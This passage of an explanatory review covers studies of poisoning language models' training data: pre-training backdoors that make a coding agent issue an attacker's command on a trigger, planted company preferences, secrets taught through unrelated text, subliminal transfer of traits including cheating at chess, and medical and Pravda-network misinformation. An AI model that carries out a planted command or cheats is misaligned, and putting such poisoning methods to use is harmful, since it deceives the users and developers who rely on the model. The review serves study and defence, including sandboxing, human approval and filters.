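The researchers suggest that clean chats overwrite the way of responding that a demonstration teaches, but don't correct the supposed fact that a declaration teaches, because it never comes up in them. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it separately. Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations of gibberish survived post-training very well, so demonstrations are not always weak.

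The success rates after each stage also fit the idea of a learned fact. At the end of pre-training, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command for an average of 30% of requests with the ordinary string, with a range of 1% to 85% across three repeated runs. The models hadn't yet learned the chat format in which the researchers tested them. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, which made the backdoor usable, and the average rose to 92.0%. It was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

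### One attempt or thirty-two

These percentages depend on a generous counting rule. The researchers gave each model about 1,000 requests and drew 32 answers to each. A request counted as a success if at least one of the 32 contained the attacker's command. If a single answer contains it with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²,

which is 48% for p = 2% and 97% for p = 10%. The paper's appendix also gives the share of single answers that contained the command. These are the results for declarations at 0.1% poison, after all of the post-training, averaged over three runs:

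| Parameters | Ordinary string, at least 1 of 32 | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6 billion** | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| **1.7 billion** | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| **4 billion** | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers defend the rule by pointing out that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attacker trying to get into any one of a company's machines. For an employee who makes a single request, the single-attempt rate is more relevant. At 4 billion parameters, that rate is about one in two for the ordinary string and one in 55 for the rare string.

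Repeated attempts also help the attacker less than the formula suggests. If every answer had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, the rare string would have worked at least once for 44% of requests, but it did for only 10.5%. About one answer in six to those requests contained the command. An attacker with the rare string would therefore gain more from using it on many different tasks than from repeating one.

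The random seed had a large effect on the success rate. It was the only difference between the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, yet their success rates ranged from 24% to 84%. At 4 billion parameters, the rates ranged from 88% to 97% for the ordinary string and from 4% to 20% for the rare one.

The researchers counted an answer if it contained the command, without running the command. Another language model checked samples of these answers and judged that 98.5% of the commands would have worked as written with the ordinary string, and 93.7% with the rare one.

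### The controls

To confirm that the poison caused the behaviour, the researchers trained one clean model of each size through the same pipeline. None issued the command. Once post-training had begun, the poisoned models never issued it on a separate test of 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from their test requests or replaced it with a harmless identifier, at most 0.06% of answers contained the command.

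After fine-tuning, the ordinary string worked about equally well with file paths from the poisoned documents (92.2%) and with new ones (92.0%), so the models had learned to react to a kind of path rather than just memorising specific paths.

Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks, because the researchers tested the two triggers on different work. The rare string came with small jobs such as looking through files or logs. The researchers excluded requests to download or install something, since these might have prompted the command by themselves. The ordinary string came with requests to set up machines or software, where the attacker's command looks more like a natural answer. The reported controls with the trigger removed used the small jobs, so they don't show how often the models would issue the command for a set-up request that mentions another company's path.

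### How little poison is enough

At 0.1%, the attacker supplies 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with less poison, using declarations and the rare string. The lowest rate came to 2,500 documents. They did each of these runs once:

| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | At least 1 of 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
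| **0.1%** | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| **0.01%** | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| **0.0005%** | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 1.4% in the last row is about 14 of 1,000 requests, or about 22 of 32,000 answers. The effect is tiny but probably real, because the same model never issued the command without the trigger. Twenty times as much poison was slightly less effective, which the researchers attributed to noise.

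The abstract of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives a success rate of roughly 92% and the lowest poison rate in the same sentence, but the success rate is for the ordinary string and the lowest poison rate is for the rare one. The ordinary string has no result at 0.0005% for the largest model. With 250 documents, it failed completely at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it failed at 0.6 billion parameters, and at 1.7 billion it left a trace after fine-tuning, which was gone by the end.

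The failure with 250 documents doesn't contradict the findings of Souly and colleagues, whose documents were more than eight times as long. The 250 shorter documents contain only about 50,000 tokens in total. Their backdoor behaviour was also harder to plant, and it had to survive post-training.

HalfLife estimates that about 3.9% of comments posted on pages with a comment section would reach a corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on some 64,000 such pages to place 2,500 texts, and on about 13 million to place 500,000. These figures are rough and assume that a comment in the middle of a page works as well as a separate document, which the agent experiments didn't test.

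### A preference that fades

The researchers who developed HalfLife also tested whether poisoned comments would affect a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with a design similar to Olmo 3. They poisoned the data with claims that one company's products were better than a rival's, using a pair of car makers, a pair of aircraft manufacturers and a pair of vaccine makers. The clean post-training was supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety examples, with no preference training or reinforcement learning.

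They tested each model on 20 new texts per pair of companies. Each text existed in two versions that differed only in which name stood where, and the score was the share of texts for which the model gave the attacker's version the higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50%. These are the results at 0.1% poison, as the difference in percentage points from a clean model of the same size:

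| Parameters | After pre-training | After clean fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **65 million** | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| **150 million** | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| **260 million** | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| **709 million** | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| **1.3 billion** | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the poison had shifted all the models by about the same amount. After fine-tuning, two fifths of that shift remained in the smallest model and less than a sixth in the two largest.

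The figures for the larger models may be partly noise, since each is based on only 60 texts. At 1.3 billion parameters, the shift remaining after fine-tuning was 2.3 points with 0.001% poison, 3.3 points with 0.01% and 2.6 points with 0.1%. A hundredfold increase in poison made no visible difference, so little of the effect can be left. The fall from 19 points to 2.6 is far too large to be this kind of noise.

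Most of these tests used poison with the labels "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily find. Poison without labels, the least conspicuous version, worked nearly as well before fine-tuning, with a shift of 18.2 points in the largest model (1.3 billion parameters). Fine-tuning removed the effect in that model, leaving a shift of −0.3 points.

### Why the two studies disagree about model size

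*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* warns that further scaling may make models more vulnerable, and its researchers expect the problem to be at least as severe in commercial models. The propaganda study's results point the other way. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, and the earlier one by Zhang and colleagues shares some features with each:

| | Zhang and colleagues | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* |
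|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| **Training text** | 100 billion tokens at every size | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter: 2.6 to 52 billion |
| **Poison at 0.1%** | 100 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 2.6 to 52 million tokens |
| **Planted behaviour** | Three backdoors and a set of false or biased beliefs | A backdoor with a command | A preference between companies |
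| **Clean post-training** | Fine-tuning and preference training | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
| **Larger models** | Leaked more of their prompts; no clear pattern otherwise | Issued the command more often | Kept less of the preference |

The studies are hard to compare mainly because they measured different things. The propaganda study has scores from before and after fine-tuning, so the share of the effect that survived can be calculated. The agent study has no useful score from before fine-tuning, because its models couldn't yet handle the chat format. Without one, a success rate that rises with model size could mean either that larger models retain a backdoor better or that they learned it better in the first place.

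The agent study does allow a comparison for the two later stages. With the ordinary string, the success rate after reinforcement learning was 92% of the rate after fine-tuning at 0.6 billion parameters, 93% at 1.7 billion and 101% at 4 billion. Models of every size therefore kept nearly all of the success rate they had after fine-tuning. The propaganda study's losses happened during fine-tuning, the one stage where the agent study can't separate learning from forgetting.

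Clean training may also affect some goals more than others. A model is trained on plenty of other text about car makers and vaccines, and fine-tuning on balanced answers may moderate its opinions. Fine-tuning doesn't counteract backdoors in this way, because clean examples almost never contain the trigger. This reasoning is plausible but untested, and one result counts against it. Zhang and colleagues planted product preferences very similar to those in the propaganda study, and the bias survived fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, without clearly declining as model size increased.

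Repetition is another possible cause. The propaganda study used 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so each text had to appear tens of thousands of times to fill 52 million tokens. The agent study used about 500,000 different documents on thousands of topics. A large model may memorise a repeated text word for word, which would leave it with a shallower preference that fine-tuning easily displaces. This too is a guess, because nobody has varied the number of distinct texts while keeping the amount of poison the same.

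How successes are counted affects how easy small effects are to detect. Clean models never issue the attacker's command, so a handful of successes in 32,000 answers stands out. A two-point shift towards the attacker's company is hard to tell from chance, because clean models already favour it about half the time. But allowing 32 attempts doesn't create the trend in the agent study, because single-attempt rates also rise with size.

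The ranges of model size barely overlap, so each trend could be correct within its own range. The amount of training may also matter. In the agent study, every model trained on the same text, which came to 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. A small model trained on so much text for its size has more opportunity to lose a rare association.

Additional runs in the agent study removed this difference by training each size on about 25 tokens per parameter. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These results don't fit the paper's claim that success rises with model size in every configuration, though they are single runs and chance could account for the jump at 1.7 billion. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher success rate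 here than in any of its three main runs, which used ten times as many poisoned documents.

Research on backdoors planted after pre-training hasn't found a consistent effect of model size on persistence across methods either. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested four ways of planting a backdoor in finished models, followed by two rounds of clean fine-tuning. One simple method had a persistence of up to 91% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but 4% in one with 1.5 billion. A second, which edits the weights directly, persisted better in larger models but never worked much more than half the time. A third, which optimises the trigger, persisted almost perfectly at every size. *Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) found that backdoors inserted by the developer persisted most in the largest models.

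Souly and colleagues also predict that larger models trained on more data will become more susceptible to poisoning, because the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same while the corpus grows. This prediction is about how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, and it could be right even if post-training removed more of the backdoor from larger models.

On present evidence, model size alone doesn't predict how much poison survives. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by testing backdoors and beliefs across the same range of model sizes with the same post-training. They found a trend with size for only one of the four goals, and suspect that their models had too little training to show others. An experiment that planted both a preference and a command in well-trained models and measured each before and after fine-tuning would settle much of the disagreement.

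### What the three teams tried as defences

All three teams tested clean post-training as their main defence. In one study it nearly erased the larger models' preference between companies, but in the others it did very little against gibberish or a well-written command backdoor. The studies used modest amounts of post-training data, though. The agent study used about 153,000 examples across its three stages, roughly a ninth of what OLMo 2 had. None of the studies varied the amount to see whether more would help.

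Ordinary tests of fluency and ability didn't reveal the poison. Without the trigger, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish models wrote as fluently as clean models. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and were about as good as it was at command-line work after post-training.

Apart from an ordinary curation pipeline, the only data treatment any of the teams tested was paraphrasing, covered earlier with HalfLife. It destroyed most string triggers but kept about two thirds of the claims about companies. Fine-tuning weakened those claims but left backdoors working. Doing both might therefore stop more poison than either step alone, but none of the teams tested this by training a model on paraphrased poison. Because declarations state a claim in ordinary prose, paraphrasing might well keep a normal-looking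 file path in them, though it would probably drop a rare string.

The propaganda study measured how many poisoned comments ordinary filters remove, but none of the teams tested a filter designed to find poison. Zhang and colleagues expect a toxicity filter to catch some harmful answers and a perplexity filter to catch gibberish, but they expect prompt-repeating and biased claims to pass. The agent study argues that a filter would need to find nearly all the poison, because a small amount is enough for an attack to work. Its results for the rare string are more encouraging. A filter that removed 90% of the 500,000 poisoned documents would leave 50,000, and that number gave a success rate of 0.8% instead of 20.0%. For the ordinary string, the more dangerous trigger, there are no results for the largest model between 250 documents and the full amount.

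Since a developer can't be sure that a corpus is clean, the agent study recommends controlling what the finished agent does. The agent can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command does limited harm, with only the permissions it needs. It can also ask a person before it takes risky actions. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the attacker's command eventually has to run, but the researchers didn't test them. They also tested only one fixed command, so it remains possible that a backdoor could adapt its actions to each machine, which might make it harder for a monitor to recognise.

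The largest models in these studies have 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers often add a middle stage of training on high-quality text that none of the three teams reproduced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could test their own models by planting harmless backdoors in the pre-training data at several poison rates, then checking which ones still work in the finished model.

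## Poisoned text that never shows the planted behaviour

In the pre-training attacks described so far, the poisoned documents either show the planted behaviour or state it as a fact, so a developer who knew the trigger could search for them. Wallace and colleagues had already hidden a film title from such a search. More recent research goes further, using training data that seems unrelated to what the model learns from it.

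### Teaching a secret without writing it down

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made language models learn a secret response to a secret prompt. Both were random strings of tokens, and the complete secret never appeared in the training data.

The method works because every training text pushes the model's weights in some direction. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on the secret response (the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest), and g_p the gradient of the loss on a poisoned text. One training step on the poisoned text changes the weights by −ηg_p, where η is the learning rate, so the loss on the secret changes by about

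−η (g_s · g_p).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the loss on the secret falls. The model becomes more likely to give the secret response without having seen it. Bouaziz and colleagues used a model of their own to adjust the poisoned texts until their combined gradient was close to the secret's. They then trained new models from scratch, with different starting weights, on data that included these texts.

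The new models had 135 million, 360 million or 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens. The main comparison used a poison rate of 0.003%, or about 150,000 of 5 billion tokens, and a rate of 0.001% also worked. When the researchers doubled and then quadrupled the corpus without adding poison, the model learned almost as much of the secret as before. The amount of poison therefore mattered more than its share of the corpus, as Souly and colleagues found with gibberish.

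According to the paper, the poison shares no sequence of tokens with the secret, but the example in its appendix repeats several short runs of tokens from the end of the secret sequence. These are pieces of the response, which doesn't appear in full. A defender who doesn't know the secret still couldn't search for them.

### Proving that a model was trained on a dataset

Bouaziz and colleagues developed this method for dataset publishers who want to know whether a developer has trained on their data. The data contributor here is the dataset's owner rather than an attacker. The owner hides the poisoned texts in the dataset before releasing it, then tests a suspect model with the secret prompt. The same idea had worked for images in *Data Taggants* (2024). Putting the secret itself into the data works even better, but a developer can hide the evidence by stopping the model from repeating its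 training text word for word.

The owner needs to see the model's ℓ most probable tokens at each step of the response, which some commercial interfaces reveal. Because the owner drew the response at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, a model that never trained on the poison can only match it by luck. Each secret token has a chance of ℓ/V of being on the model's list, or about 0.04% for ℓ = 20 and V = 49,136. For a response of n tokens, the chance of at least k matches is

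p = Σ C(n, j) (ℓ/V)^j (1 − ℓ/V)^(n−j), summed over j = k, …, n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens out of n. With 20 secret tokens, even four matches would happen by luck only about once in 7.6 billion tests. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the researchers report a p of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The best rival method reached 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and it needed all of the model's probabilities.

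An owner who accuses a developer only when p is below one in a million will therefore wrongly accuse at most one in a million innocent models, whatever their design. There is no such limit on missed cases. In one test, only 20% of the secret tokens were among the smallest model's top 20 tokens, compared with 100% for the largest model. A court would also want evidence that the owner chose the secret before seeing the model. A positive test doesn't show how the developer got the texts, since the texts worked equally well in a different dataset.

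Further training on a billion clean tokens didn't weaken the secret in models of any size. But those tokens came from the same sources as the pre-training text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the secret would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Traits that pass through random numbers

The owner in *Winter Soldier* has to compute the poison deliberately. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a model's ordinary output passes on a trait without anyone designing it to.

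*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the main subliminal learning experiment, which uses a teacher model and a student model. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love a certain animal, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers. They then fine-tune the student, which starts as a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

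Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 number sequences per trait and confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested preferences for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, about 78% of the student's answers named him, compared with 0.06% of the control student's.

Reading these numbers wouldn't help a defender. For one of the animals, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's sequences from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

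The transfer often failed, though. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that preferred those animals. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. In the original experiments, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the starting model matters

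The original study explained the effect by the starting weights that the teacher and student share. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. For any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in outputs. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

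Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompt, even one about numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is. This doesn't guarantee that a particular trait comes along. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two Js, and the overlap can be negative.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters. They used versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed in their random starting weights, in the order of their pre-training data, or in both. They counted a run as a clear success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

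| What teacher and student shared | Clear successes | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything (the same model)** | 97% | 35.3 |
| **Starting weights only** | 47% | 6.0 |
| **Data order only** | 16% | 1.9 |
| **Neither** | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect in the last row is still far larger than chance would produce, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary. But without one, the effect is usually tiny, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

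Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, question whether the effect is robust. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instructions at the start of each chat. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left them out, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues later found transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential, but the sensitivity to context remains a practical obstacle for an attacker.

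### The supplier of synthetic data

Training one model on another's text is a cheap way to pass on skills. A company that builds a model and supplies its text is both an upstream developer and a data contributor. It may provide a large part of a dataset, far more than a blog commenter could. Even an honest supplier could pass on a trait it doesn't know its model has.

Many companies build on the same few open models, so a supplier and a customer could easily share a starting model. Dubiński and colleagues tested what else can pass between such models. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's names. In another test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a chess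 game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

In both tests, the students learned from the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, which contain more information than the text alone and which a supplier who delivers only text doesn't provide. The French backdoor also transferred through text alone, but this took a differently built teacher and 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, didn't transfer through text at all.

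A supplier can use ordinary prose to pass a behaviour between models that don't share a starting point. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had teacher models with a hidden preference write short answers to everyday instructions, then removed every answer that seemed related to that preference. The preference still passed between models from different companies, for example from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subject, but they haven't identified the features responsible.

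The supplier might not need to generate text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing examples by how well they agree with a biased teacher. A check for machine-written text could miss such a dataset, because people may have written every example in it.

### What filters can still catch

The poison in *Winter Soldier* looks like gibberish, and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of it low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise it, and they leave stealthier versions to future work. They also suggest filtering by perplexity, but the poison's average perplexity was only 8.6, and they give no figure for clean text. They inserted the same texts repeatedly, so removing duplicates might weaken the attack too.

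Filters did much worse against *Phantom Transfer*. Draganov and colleagues first checked their word-frequency filter and their language-model judge on a conventional backdoor dataset, where both found all the poison. On the new poison, neither found more than 6%. The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 mini, measured as the share of 50 questions about its favourites to which it answered with the teacher's preference:

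| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Removing 10% of examples at random** | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| **A judge that knew the target and the method** | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| **Paraphrasing every answer** | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| **A classifier trained on this very poison** | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Models trained on clean data scored close to zero. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate by half or more for three of the four targets, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It didn't stop the attack, and for the fourth target, the United Kingdom, the rate was higher after paraphrasing.

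Questioning the trained model revealed more than reading the data. When the researchers asked a poisoned model directly about its preferences, a second model flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged one in the clean model 30% of the time. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Developers can also change how they train. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised the student for departing from its starting model's predictions, with a penalty that weakened during training. This cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2 when the student trained on number sequences, and from 3.32 points to 0.85 when it trained on worked solutions to maths problems. The student trained on maths solutions still kept nearly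 all of its improvement at maths. The method requires a starting model the developer trusts, so it can't protect pre-training from scratch.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest auditing the gradients that a dataset produces instead of its words. In their tests, these gradients correlated with the hidden trait. The audit would be harder for a defender who doesn't know which trait to look for.

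### What the attacker has to know

An attacker using the *Winter Soldier* method doesn't need access to the victim's model, but does need a similar model to compute the poison. Knowing the victim's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also helps. When a 360-million-parameter victim model used a different tokenizer from the attacker's, 59% of the secret tokens were still among its 20 most likely predictions, but the statistical guarantee no longer held. The planted responses were random tokens, so these experiments don't show that the method could plant a harmful action.

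To transfer a trait through numbers, the supplier should know which model the customer will start from, and preferably how the customer formats chats. *Phantom Transfer* requires neither, but the supplier needs to poison a large share of the fine-tuning data. In the main tests, all the data was poisoned. In a smaller test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the poison rate mattered here rather than the count. None of these studies tested whether a trait can pass through a few web comments in a pre-training corpus, which would be a far smaller share.

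A customer can therefore reduce the risk by using several suppliers. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that mixing data from several teacher models mostly suppressed the transfer, though this protects less if the teachers share the same trait.

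## Planting false beliefs: medical misinformation and propaganda sites

A data contributor who only wants a model to repeat a falsehood needs no trigger. The poisoned documents can simply state the false claim, which the model can then repeat to anyone who asks about the subject. In controlled training, such claims had already shifted small models' preferences between products or companies, both in Zhang and colleagues' work and in the propaganda study. Medical falsehoods could do more harm, and pro-Russian websites already publish millions of articles a year that a crawler can collect.

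### False medical articles in a public dataset

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack of this kind in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine). They put medical misinformation into the Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used, and trained models on the altered copies. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appeared more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the false articles, which replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. The resulting models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful text about other medical subjects.

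The researchers then lowered the poison to 0.001% of the training data. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) that harmful answers to adversarial prompts still rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained false information at this level. Both may be right, because the first figure is an increase and the second is a share of all answers. But the 7% figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a clean model, which also makes medical mistakes.

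The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Poisoning 0.001% of the training data would take 20 million tokens, or 500 per article, at less than a quarter of a cent per article. The researchers only calculated the cost for Llama 2, although a summary by NYU Langone, their institution, gives the impression that they poisoned both Llama 2 and GPT-4.

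The $100 covers writing the articles but not getting them into a corpus. If the attacker posted them as comments, they would need about a million pages with comment sections, given HalfLife's inclusion probability of 3.9%. They could also publish the articles on their own website. According to Artsi and colleagues, about 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from sources without moderators, where no one would remove a false article.

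The estimate for Llama 2 also assumes that the number of poisoned documents must grow with the corpus, unlike the 250 documents behind Souly and colleagues' backdoor. This is plausible for a false claim about vaccines, because millions of clean documents discuss them. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared the medical claims in training corpora with what models wrote. Models' repetition of an unsupported claim correlated more closely with the share of documents in favour of it than with the number of such documents. This correlation comes from ordinary web text with no planted claims, but it suggests that spreading a lie about a rare disease would take far fewer documents than spreading one about vaccines.

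The wording of the question also affected the models' answers in that study. All the models denied that vaccines contain microchips when asked whether there was any evidence for it, but two invented technical explanations when asked how vaccines contain microchips.

The clinician Carew points out that Alber and colleagues used only one training dataset. It is therefore unclear how far their percentages apply to newer corpora with different sources and filters.

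### Why exams miss a false belief

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that a benchmark score averages many questions, few of which concern the planted claims. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found the same with a general exam of 14,042 questions. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. The copy trained on false statements scored 0.31 percentage points lower than the other. Both scored about 4 points below the original model, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

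Tian and Rizoiu show that when a developer asks a model directly about a suspected falsehood, the answer can wrongly suggest that the model has learned it or that it hasn't. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact. The models assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

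They then used the same models in a game with a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is among a given group of four, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with models trained on true statements. But training on the falsehood also reduced correct picks in another way, because contradictory answers often led the rule to a third city. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%.

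The false statements could also change a model's picks on the boards when it still preferred the true capital on the direct question. With half as many false statements, two small models each preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smaller model, those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. A developer who asked only the direct question would have concluded that these facts were unaffected.

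Real misinformation is often more a story than a single fact. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on these posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

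The models often repeated the claim about arrests without the inflated number. In a further test, the misleading wording led models to make claims about arrests even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. A fact-checker who looked only for the number 183 would therefore miss much of the false story. The posts made up 1.76% of a small dataset, a far higher concentration than an attack through the web would achieve, so these rates show what kind of damage to look for but not how common it would be.

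Alber and colleagues' own defence checks each answer as the model produces it. A program picks out the medical terms and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. If the graph doesn't support the relationship in the answer, the program flags the answer. The check needs no access to the model's weights or training data, and works whether a falsehood comes from an attacker or an honest mistake.

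It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues give its precision, the share of flagged content that really was harmful, as 81.3%. They also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the 91.9%. With these numbers the precision should be 80.3%, so one of the published figures is probably a slip. Either way, about one alarm in five was false.

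That proportion could be much worse in everyday use, because precision depends on how much of the text is harmful. If half of the tested statements were harmful, the program flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 1% of a hospital chatbot's statements were harmful, it would flag about 24 harmless statements for every harmful one, and doctors might soon ignore it. The graph also has to be correct and up to date, and TechSpot notes that even the medical literature contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

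### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of Moscow-based websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Axios's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counted 150 sites and reported that they write nothing original and copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reported that by 2025 it had 370 sites and published about six million articles.

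Few people read the propaganda sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one site's homepage had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The low traffic is one reason the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suspected that the sites exist to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this practice "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, described the same aim in January 2025, when he told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

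An earlier audit found some of the Pravda network's text in Common Crawl, a common source of training data, so models may have been trained on it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes another possible route, through Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites. An editor who cites one may bring a false claim into an article that developers trust more than an unknown website.

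NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the first widely cited test of the network's effect on chatbots. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. They reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

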